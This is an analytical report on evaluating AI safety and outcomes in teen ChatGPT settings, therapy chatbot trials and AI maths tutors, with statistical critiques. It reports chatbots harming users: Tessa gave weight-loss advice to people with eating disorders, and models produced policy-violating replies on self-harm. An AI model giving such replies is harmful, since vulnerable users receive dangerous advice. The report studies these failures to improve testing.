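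OpenAI's own tests produced much better results. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, OpenAI's two new models scored about 98–99% on self-harm under the rules for teenagers. The tests used some of the hardest cases from real conversations and ran without the product's additional safeguards, so extra filters can't explain why OpenAI's result is better than the institute's. The difference more likely comes from what each test counts as a failure. OpenAI checks whether a reply breaks a policy, while the institute also checks whether ChatGPT refers a teenager to help when it should.

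The before-and-after design can't cleanly separate the effect of the teenage settings from that of a new model. OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's everyday model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with GPT-5.6 on August 6, less than two weeks before it launched the teenage version. Much of the institute's first round therefore probably tested the old model, while the second tested the new model and the teenage settings together. The results still describe what a teenager would have encountered in each period. But if a protection got worse, the new model could be responsible, and the teenage settings might even have improved its replies.

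### Gains that disappear in the next model

OpenAI's own results make that explanation plausible. The August report was OpenAI's first to include separate tests for under-18s. It also included long conversations with simulated users designed to provoke bad replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies for the new models and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant.

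| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-18s: eating disorders | 63.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| Under-18s: age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5 | 86.5 | 85.7 |
| Under-18s: self-harm | 97.7 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Under-18s: emotional reliance | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Long conversations: self-harm | 96.7 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| Long conversations: emotional reliance | 98.9 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
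| Long conversations: psychosis and delusions | 99.1 | 98.1 | 97.7 |

In long conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke a policy rose from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, an increase OpenAI calls statistically significant. The share had been 14.8% with the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, so GPT-5.6 Sol lost more than half of the June update's improvement.

These percentages are per reply. If violations were independent, a 20-reply conversation would have a 51% chance of having no violations with the June model, but only a 12% chance with Sol. The true figures are probably higher because violations cluster in some conversations, but the gap between the models is still large.

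OpenAI released the model anyway. When it tried the model on real users, it saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The simulated users may be unrealistic, but real traffic is also a weak test of rare events. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in a million. If the rate of bad replies to those messages doubled from 1% to 2%, the company would have to detect an increase from five bad replies to ten per million messages.

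Small test sets cause a similar problem. The eating disorder score rose by 17 points, yet OpenAI found no statistically significant differences on the under-18 tests. If the two models' results were independent, a rise that large would be significant with more than about 50 cases per model, so the set may be smaller than that. A tester would need about 435 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, so finding no significant change in a much smaller set is weak evidence that no such fall occurred.

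One kind of safety can also improve while another declines. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its voice model GPT-Live-1 against its existing voice system. OpenAI reported that, on difficult prompts, compliance rose from 89% to 96% for self-harm but fell from 88% to 82% for emotional reliance. The company described the fall as slight, but the failure rate rose by half, from 12% to 18%. An average across the two categories would have hidden this decline. Speech may well encourage attachment more than text does.

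The next generation needed its own tests for the same reason. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18, but a result for one model doesn't establish how others in its family behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October 7 update of those two models, includes a separate section on under-18s, long simulated conversations about mental health, and MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists another update to Luna on October 29. OpenAI warns that its tests and scoring change over time, so scores from different reports are generally not comparable. To show whether a protection has weakened, it has to run the old and new models on the same version of a test.

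Outside testers struggle to keep up with this pace. The institute published its assessment on October 7, the same day as OpenAI's report on the updated GPT-6 models. Parents who read the assessment were reading about an earlier version of ChatGPT, and a newer version might have fixed some of the problems or introduced others. Testers could avoid much of this delay if OpenAI let them run their prompts before each release. Changing one layer at a time, or at least testing the new model with and without the teenage settings, would also help them tell which change had caused a problem.

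Retesting the model alone would still miss several of the failures the institute found, because alerts, age prediction and Study Hours are separate parts of the product. An alert can fail to reach a parent even when the model's replies are perfect. Testing these features requires complete accounts, including new and long-used ones, registered to both teenagers and adults. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a natural place to report error rates for age prediction and alerts.

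Retesting also has little value unless a bad result changes what the company does. Holding back GPT-5.6 entirely would have delayed improvements, because Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on OpenAI's tests and scored higher on eating disorders. But OpenAI could already move sensitive conversations to a safer model. It could therefore have kept the June model for conversations about self-harm until the new one matched it, and used the new model for all other conversations straight away.

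## Therapy chatbots in clinical trials

A clinical trial tests one version of a chatbot, and its results may not hold once that version changes. An early example is Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders that was supposed to deliver a fixed programme called Body Positive. Behavioural health researchers supported its creation in 2018, Gizmodo reported, and a company now called Cass helped design it. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, Elizabeth Thompson, chief executive of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), said the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Thompson also cited a randomised trial of Tessa with 700 women, according to *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

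In May 2023, NEDA was closing its national helpline and promoting the chatbot Tessa. By then Tessa had gained AI features, which Michigan Public (2023) identified as the cause of the harmful advice it gave. Sharon Maxwell, who had lived with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa and published the result. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* recounts that the first message presented recovery and sustainable weight loss as compatible. Tessa's later recommendations included losing one to two pounds a week, counting calories, weighing weekly, and measuring body fat with skinfold calipers. This is ordinary diet advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder.

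Morris (2023) reported in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* that NEDA took Tessa offline less than a week after announcing that it would replace its helpline staff. NEDA blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot. But people with eating disorders are bound to ask about weight loss, and a psychologist who tried Tessa got similar answers. NEDA told reporters that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa before NEDA saw any such advice (The Washington Times, 2023). If the 700 women used the fixed programme, as Thompson's account suggests, their trial could not have shown what the generative version would write.

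### The Therabot trial

Therabot, from Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, generates its own replies. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on it in 2019, according to Valley News (2026). Jacobson told Crisis Now that the trial used two open models, Falcon and Llama 2. The team fine-tuned its model (trained an existing model further) on expert-curated therapy dialogues. Development took more than 100,000 hours of work, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, The Mental Elf's independent review of the trial. Therabot follows a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that teaches people to accept difficult thoughts as well as challenge them.

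*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to receive access to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot users received daily reminders for four weeks and kept access for another four weeks without reminders.

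The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means in standard deviations, and a d of 0.8 or more conventionally counts as large.

| Symptoms | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9, a scale from 0 to 27) | Down 6.13 points with Therabot, 2.63 on the waiting list | Down 7.93 and 4.22 points |
| Anxiety | d = 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | d = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
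| Weight concerns | d = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | d = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

At four weeks, depression scores on the PHQ-9 had fallen by 3.5 points more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list. This difference is about 0.6 standard deviations of the individual changes, though the published effect sizes for anxiety and eating disorder concerns may have been calculated differently. A five-point fall is clinically meaningful for a patient. The average Therabot user improved by more than that, but people on the waiting list also improved, by 43% as much. Publicity about the trial tends to omit the improvement in the waiting-list group. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), for example, reports average reductions among Therabot users alone of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorder concerns.

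### Staff behind the chatbot

Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after it sent them, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. A runtime observer, by contrast, can stop a bad reply before the user reads it. In high-risk chats, the chatbot tried to help with the crisis while a flashing button linked directly to emergency services and crisis lines. Jacobson told Crisis Now that a member of the care team also called or texted the user.

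Heinz and colleagues report that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. About 101 people used the chatbot, Therabot, and sent an average of 260 messages each. If it answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000, or one for every eight users.

The trial's results therefore apply to Therabot with staff watching it. Someone who mentions suicide and then gets a phone call from the care team has received human help, so the results can't show how that person would have fared with the chatbot alone. This supervision would also be hard to expand. At the same rate, a service with a million similar users would need about 140,000 safety interventions over the same length of time.

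Researchers could learn more about unsupervised safety by recording what the automated safeguards had already done before each intervention. It would be reassuring if the chatbot had directed the user to a crisis line in all 15 cases before anyone called, but if it had done so in only five, a version without staff would clearly be unsafe. Testing the monitoring staff also requires real emergencies. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a small pilot, 8% of participants triggered an alert and staff reviewed every alert within two hours. No case met the criteria for contacting the user, so the pilot shows that staff can review alerts promptly but doesn't show whether they can handle a crisis.

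Therabot's developers have not used their results to justify removing the staff. Dartmouth repeats their warning that generative AI can become dangerous to people in crisis if clinicians don't oversee it. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved studies, and Heinz could not say when or whether it would reach the market.

### What a waiting list cannot separate

Besides therapeutic content, Therabot users received daily reminders, got replies whenever they wrote, and knew they were getting a new treatment, while people on the waiting list knew they were not. Any of these differences could change how people feel or how they fill in a questionnaire. Heinz and colleagues tried to give both groups similar amounts of contact with the research team, but they couldn't hide from participants which group they were in. About 27% of participants were also receiving other treatment.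 Random assignment should spread them evenly between the groups, though chance imbalances are more likely in a trial of this size than in a larger one.

A waiting list is still a fair comparison for some decisions. A health service with a year-long queue may have nothing else to offer, and the trial estimates the total benefit of offering supervised access to Therabot. It doesn't show that the 100,000 hours of development were necessary, because an ordinary chatbot or a friendly daily text message might have produced much of the same improvement. Testing that would require an active comparison, in which the other group also receives a plausible intervention. Heinz and colleagues call for one, but other researchers have continued to use waiting lists. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) used one to test a well-being system and names the lack of an active control as an important limitation.

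### Later trials with active comparisons

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, made the most direct comparison between a therapy chatbot and a general one. They randomly assigned 147 adults to three weeks of ChatMind (a chatbot for solution-focused therapy), ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention. Both chatbots reduced depression on the PHQ-9 compared with no intervention (d = −0.47 for ChatMind and −0.44 for ChatGPT; negative values mean fewer symptoms). Neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, and 39% of its users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's.

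Therapeutic design may therefore add little to a capable general chatbot, but the trial was too small to establish this. With 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, a standard test has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.55 standard deviations or larger, so the trial could easily have missed a modest advantage for ChatMind.

The largest trial gave a more favourable result. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Anxiety fell by about 2.2 points more with Kai than in either other group on the GAD-7, a scale from 0 to 21. Depression fell by 2 points more with Kai than on the waiting list. Kai had no effect on symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder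 (PTSD).

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the trial, gives the scores behind these differences for 977 of the students. Average anxiety fell by only 0.9 points with Kai. It rose by 1.2 points both in group therapy and on the waiting list, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Kai may have protected its users during a stressful period, which would be a benefit. But the group therapy was a weak comparison, because anxiety rose as much with it as with no treatment. The groups had about 20 members each, too many for much individual attention.

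Total time doesn't explain the difference. Students averaged about 82 minutes a week with Kai and about 77 in group sessions, which lasted 90 minutes each. But Kai was available at any hour and adapted its content to each student, so the trial can't show which of these features mattered. Among waiting-list students who began above the clinical cutoff for anxiety, only 7% had dropped below it after 12 weeks, compared with 54% for PTSD. High scores usually fall somewhat without treatment, so 7% is surprisingly low.

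Independent researchers should repeat the trial, especially because Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai's developer, according to HCPLive. They should also check whether users become dependent on Kai. Lonelier students had larger reductions in anxiety and wrote about twice as much to Kai, and they may be the most likely to let a chatbot replace human company.

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a clear null result for a maternal health chatbot that was not designed as therapy. Researchers gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from American ethnic minorities either the chatbot or monthly children's books. After a year, the difference between the groups was 0.10 points for anxiety (95% interval −0.77 to 0.96) and −0.23 for depression (−1.05 to 0.59). Unlike the comparison between ChatMind and ChatGPT, this result is precise enough to make an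 average benefit of much more than one point unlikely. However, the researchers did not select participants for distress, so many had little room to improve.

Heavier users of the maternal chatbot had higher anxiety, whereas students who sent Kai more messages improved more. Neither pattern shows the effect of heavy use, because participants chose how much to write. Anxious people may use a chatbot more, and people who feel better may be more willing to continue.

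The average benefit across trials is smaller than Therabot's results suggest. In *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026), Yesil summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The average effect on depression was −0.21 standard deviations, but a stricter method gave an interval that included zero. The effect on anxiety was −0.14 and not statistically significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few reported much about safety or followed people beyond three months. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, which pooled a different set of trials, found a larger effect on depression (−0.40) but almost none on anxiety (−0.03). A small benefit for depression therefore seems likely, while Kai's strong result for anxiety is unusual.

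### Symptom scales and rubric scores

A symptom scale measures whether the person feels better, while a rubric scores only what the chatbot wrote, so their results can differ. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored a chatbot on a scale for human therapists. The chatbot did very well on empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual. Only a trial that also tracked patients' symptoms could show how much that weakness matters.

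In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a pilot with 45 students in which users' writing became more positive with a chatbot for practising therapy skills than with a general chatbot. They caution that this does not establish clinical efficacy. The exercise itself can prompt people to write more positively, even if their symptoms have not improved.

Symptom scales are a poor way to find unreliable replies. A person's depression score covers two weeks and reflects sleep, work and relationships as well as hundreds of messages with the chatbot. Therabot's average results were good even though staff had to correct 13 replies, and nobody could have inferred those errors from the questionnaires. With a rubric, testers can identify the exact message that went wrong, and they can deliberately test rare situations.

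Some people can also do badly even when the average improves. If changes in depression scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of Therabot users would have stayed the same or got worse over four weeks, compared with 33% of people on the waiting list. This comparison favours Therabot overall, but the chatbot could still have harmed some of the 16%.

Trials are slow as well. Llama 2 was outdated by the time Therabot's results appeared in 2025, and a developer that moves to a new model can't wait another year for symptom data. It makes sense to use trials to establish that a kind of treatment helps, and rubrics to check that each new version still behaves acceptably. Without that check, the trial's findings may no longer hold for the version people are using, as happened with Tessa.

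### How many people it takes to detect rare harm

Neither method shows how often a chatbot seriously harms its users. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports on a review of 119 papers that listed 22 types of harm from chatbots but concluded that it remains unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur. Kuta and colleagues reported no adverse events, but this is reassuring only if they could have expected to see some.

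If each user independently has a probability p of suffering some harm during a trial, the probability that none of n users suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

When none of n people in a trial suffers a serious harm, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate at about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If none of 300 people is harmed, the true rate could still be about 1%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in a group that size (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). For a product with a million users, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 people harmed.

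*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults who used a model from Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. Their depression and anxiety fell considerably within ten weeks, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much they would have fallen anyway. Even if no one in a study of this size attempted suicide, the true rate could still be 1%. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, 104 people used either chatbot, which is enough to rule out only rates above about 2.9%. To rule out a harm that affects more than one user in 10,000, researchers would need to find no cases among about 30,000 users.

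When a harm also occurs without chatbots, trials need even more participants, because researchers have to show that the harm is more common among users. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would require about 23,500 people in each group, far more than in any therapy chatbot trial described here.

The rule also assumes, optimistically, that researchers notice every case and that participants resemble later users. Kai's trial excluded people with psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts and those already in psychotherapy, and 36% of its participants did not complete the three-month follow-up. Excluding people at high risk protects them during a trial, but a public app will reach them anyway. Contributors to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* disagree about whether to restrict use in the meantime. The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman would restrict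 it for people with psychotic disorders or a risk of suicide. Holly Dubois warns that limits could hold back treatment for people who have long lacked it, since more than half of American counties have no psychiatrist.

Developers could reduce this conflict by admitting higher-risk users in stages, with staff reading their conversations, and by actively looking for serious events and counting them after release. The rule of three would put the maximum rate of harmful advice among Tessa's 2,500 users at 0.12%, but only if someone had read every conversation. NEDA instead learned of the problem from a user's social media post.

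## AI tutors that give hints instead of answers

Some AI tutors give hints instead of answers, usually because a system prompt instructs the model to withhold the solution. Therapy trials depend mostly on patients' self-reports, but education researchers can test what students can do without AI. They need this unassisted test to find out whether the guardrail helps.

### Practice scores and unassisted tests

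When a student practises with AI, the score reflects both the student's ability and the model's help:

practice score = what the student can do alone + what the AI adds

If the AI does enough of the work, a student's score can rise while their own ability stagnates or falls. The Chinese students in Strömberg's study got higher homework grades but lower closed-book exam scores. Course grades can mislead in the same way because they often include homework. The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades, and the effect points to outsourced work* describes a study of more than 500,000 grades at a Texas university. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with a lot of writing and coding, and the effect appeared mainly in homework.

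Many researchers who study AI tutors don't measure learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Of these, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, such as whether a reply identified the student's mistake, but only 34 reported any outcome for the learner or the task. Researchers can use a rubric to check that a tutor withheld the answer, but a student can still learn nothing from a reply that meets every criterion.

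### The Turkish high-school trial

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the experiment that made this problem widely known. Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024) covered the early results, and a journal published the trial in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a later exercise that simulated the trial, explains that the school already placed students in ordinary classes at random. This let the researchers randomise 50 whole classes, excluding honours classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised, then took an exam without AI or notes.

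One group practised with only their textbook and notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had a system prompt for each problem. Each prompt contained the correct solution, common student mistakes, teachers' advice on responding to those mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

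| Group | Practice score compared with textbook group | Exam score compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

GPT Base helped students solve more problems but left them worse at solving problems alone, probably because many asked for the answer. GPT Tutor avoided that harm, but, as Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) point out in *Turning Errors into Successes*, its users learned no more than students who had only a textbook and notes. Their practice scores more than doubled without any detectable gain on the exam, so practice scores were misleading even for GPT Tutor.

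The trial can't show how much of the difference in students' results between the two chatbots came from withholding answers. GPT-4 solved these problems correctly only about half the time, so students who used GPT Base saw many wrong solutions, while GPT Tutor had the correct ones in its prompt. Separating the two effects would have required another group with a chatbot that had the correct solutions and gave them out freely. Current models rarely get high-school maths wrong, so wrong solutions would matter less in a repeat of the trial. Copying might matter more, because a more accurate chatbot is more tempting to copy from.

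Unrestricted help does not always reduce learning. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a trial in which 334 university students prepared for an exam with rewards for doing well. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations compared with the textbook alone. Students who could use the tutor throughout did significantly better than students who first had to read on their own. That restriction delayed the tutor's help, whereas GPT Tutor's prompt limited what the help contained, so the two trials do not directly conflict. The students' motives may also have differed. Someone who expects a reward for an exam has a reason to ask for explanations, while a teenager in a practice session may just want to finish. Withholding answers probably most helps students who would otherwise copy them.

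### Two years of Khanmigo

Khanmigo, which the nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023, brought the same idea to ordinary schools. It appears beside Khan Academy's exercises and responds with hints and questions. (ChatGPT's Study Mode works similarly.) *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

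The students were behind in maths and already had daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other maths software.

Students in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week and gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year on the district's maths test. The gain was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more. A gain of 0.1 would move an average student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The evidence for an effect is fairly weak. The main result, which measures gains per term, is significant by the usual test, but a stricter test gave a p-value of 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

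These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. In the second year, the students in the chosen grades spent about 60% of their terms in the sessions. Dividing the effect by that share estimates the gain for a student who took part all year:

0.084 / 0.6 = 0.14

Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises this larger number in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The number is a reasonable estimate if the programme helped students only while they attended, but too high if some of the benefit lasted after they left. It also covers the whole programme, including the exercises, so it doesn't measure the AI tutor's contribution separately.

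Khanmigo may have contributed very little. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found gains of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 in the classes that used their time most efficiently. Students in the trial practised for 10.8 hours in the second year, so these rates predict a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 without any AI. The actual gain was 0.084, which practice alone could explain, although the trial is too imprecise to rule out a modest contribution from Khanmigo.

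The chat records suggest why. About 96% of students in the second year messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student used it on only a third of practice days. Even in exercises where they had made a mistake, the typical student asked it for help only 17% of the time. Of all messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. One student demanded the answer, arguing that there was no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong. A bare answer isn't necessarily lazy, since a question like "what is six times eight?" needs only a number. But few students started a conversation about something they did not understand.

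In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students, and the organisation has since redesigned it to step in automatically during practice.

Low use is common elsewhere too. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme that expected students to complete two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Teachers may be able to increase use by assigning the work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that 6,000 middle schoolers in Arizona could use. Teachers chose the problems. Only 6% of students used Goblins for at least half an hour a week, but half solved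 at least two problems a week. Those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less, though this may be because they were more motivated.

### A college assistant that few students used

In October 2026, Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland reported that an AI assistant appeared to lower students' grades. Their study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The researchers randomly chose half of the instructors to add the assistant to their course pages. It ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

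Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant than in other sections of the same course, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 36th percentile. Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to college as for other students.

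These are very large effects for a tool that hardly anyone used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. If the whole effect came from the students who used it, their average loss would have to be:

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

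A loss that large would put an average student in the bottom 1%, which is not believable. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* also reports lower grades and participation among students who had access to the assistant but never used it, so the assistant's replies are unlikely to be the main cause.

Other explanations are possible. Students may have taken an official assistant as permission to use ChatGPT for their coursework, or instructors may have changed how they taught. The two groups may also have differed by chance, since each had only 15 instructors and a few strict graders could have a noticeable effect. Final grades depend on each instructor's standards and usually include coursework, so they measure learning less well than a single test that all students take unassisted.

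The trial also provides little evidence about hints, because the assistant gave direct answers by default and only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of term. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of requests, and for feedback on their own work in fewer than 1%.

In an experiment in Chile, reported in *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) gave about 300 economics students a course-specific AI assistant. Encouraging students to use it before the midterm exam increased use but did not improve their results. Before the final exam, Gallegos gave students guidance on using it to learn, which raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations. Students can therefore benefit when a teacher changes how they ask for help, even if the model stays the same.

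A smaller study in Tehran supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) gave two groups the same chatbot but trained only one group to ask it for reasoning and stepwise hints. The researchers coded the chats against six rules for using the chatbot to learn. The trained group followed an average of 3.2 rules, compared with 2.4 in the other group. Students who followed more of the rules also tended to do better on unassisted quizzes. But the final analysis included only 37 students, and the researchers regrouped some of them by how they had actually used the chatbot, so the quiz results may reflect differences between the students.

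### When a student stays stuck

A rule against giving answers does not specify what a tutor should do when its first hint fails. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues studied this problem in 1,260 sessions with an AI chemistry tutor at an American university (*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, 2026). They counted a student as stuck, or at an impasse, after a wrong, vague or hesitant answer or a request for help.

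The researchers took 150 such moments and compared three replies to each. One came from a model told only to act as a tutor, and another from a model also told to guide the student without giving the answer. The third came from the real tutor, whose long prompt contained a series of planning questions with reference answers and an instruction to give increasingly specific hints after mistakes. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained each kind of help.

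| Type of help | Plain tutor | Told not to give the answer | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to a question or request | 50.7 | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| Partial answer or hint | 43.3 | 0.0 | 39.3 |
| Follow-up question | 62.7 | 100.0 | 35.3 |
| Check of the student's understanding | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.3 |

The short instruction made the model ask a question every time and never give a partial answer. A developer who adds one line about guiding the student may get a tutor that gives neither hints nor answers. The detailed instructions produced much more varied help. Some of the difference may come from the models, because the real tutor ran on GPT-4o and the other two ran on GPT-5.6.

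In the real sessions, students gave a completely correct answer right after 39.7% of their first stuck messages. By the sixth stuck message in a row, the rate fell to 18.8%. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because students who are still stuck after six attempts tend to have harder problems or weaker preparation. The tutor's choice of reply also seemed to matter. When one of its planning questions failed, 28.1% of students recovered on their next turn if it asked another, compared with 39.8% if it addressed their mistake instead. The 39.8% figure comes from only 88 cases, and the tutor may have addressed mistakes mainly when they were easy to identify.

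In a fifth of the sessions, students left before reaching the calculation stage. In many of these sessions, the tutor had repeatedly asked which concepts were relevant and the student couldn't say. Repeating the question doesn't help a student who doesn't know that an atomic mass is a weighted average to work that out.

Ahtisham and colleagues recommend that tutors start with a question, then address the specific error, then work through part of the problem if needed. This seems sensible, but it gives students an incentive to stay stuck. Students using older tutoring software often clicked through the hints until it revealed the answer, and a student could do the same here by typing "idk" three times. A developer could reduce this by requiring a real attempt before the tutor gets more specific. Recovery on the next turn also measures only how students do with help, so a test without help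 would still be needed to show that they learn more this way.

### Requiring students to correct their errors

Asher and colleagues tested a tutor that steps in after every mistake, so that students don't have to ask for help. In their November 2026 experiment, 400 American adults who could not set up a basic equation for the length of a fence practised on three similar problems and received one of four kinds of feedback. One group saw only the correct equation, and a second also got a standard explanation of it. A third got the standard explanation plus a short account of their own mistakes, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The fourth had a conversation with the same model, which withheld the answer and asked guiding questions until they could correct the equation.

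People in the conversation group corrected 64% of their errors this way. On test questions similar to the practice problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who received standard or personalised explanations. Personalised explanations, in which the AI described the person's mistake, did not measurably outperform standard ones, and neither reliably outperformed seeing the correct equation. This weakens the case for products that sell personalised feedback.

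The result is more convincing because the researchers had publicly predicted that the conversations would not help. They had also expected people to find them time-consuming and demanding. The sessions did take nearly twice as long, but participants found them more interesting and less frustrating.

The main reason for caution is that people in the conversation group spent longer on the material, and the others might have caught up if they had used that time for more practice problems. The participants took the test right after a session of roughly 20 minutes, and as paid adults they may have been more willing to answer a tutor's questions than a 13-year-old in a remedial class. Still, the design addresses the low use of Khanmigo, because a student who makes a mistake enters the conversation automatically.

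### Human tutors who approve or use AI suggestions

Keeping a human tutor involved is another way to start the conversation and catch bad replies. Google and the British maths platform Eedi tried this with LearnLM, a model that Google had trained further for teaching, in a 2025 trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform opened a chat when a student's answer revealed a misconception. The researchers randomly varied whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them. An expert tutor read every draft and could rewrite it before it went out. In both cases, students believed they were talking to a human.

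The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with no changes or only one or two characters changed. They edited the remaining 23.6% more heavily. If those edits were spread evenly, a conversation with ten drafts would have only a 7% chance of needing no substantial edits:

0.764¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

Tutors also edit for tone, length and personal taste, so this does not mean that 93% of unsupervised conversations would contain a harmful message. The approval rate can overstate quality if tutors were too busy to read closely, so other experts would need to check a sample of approved messages.

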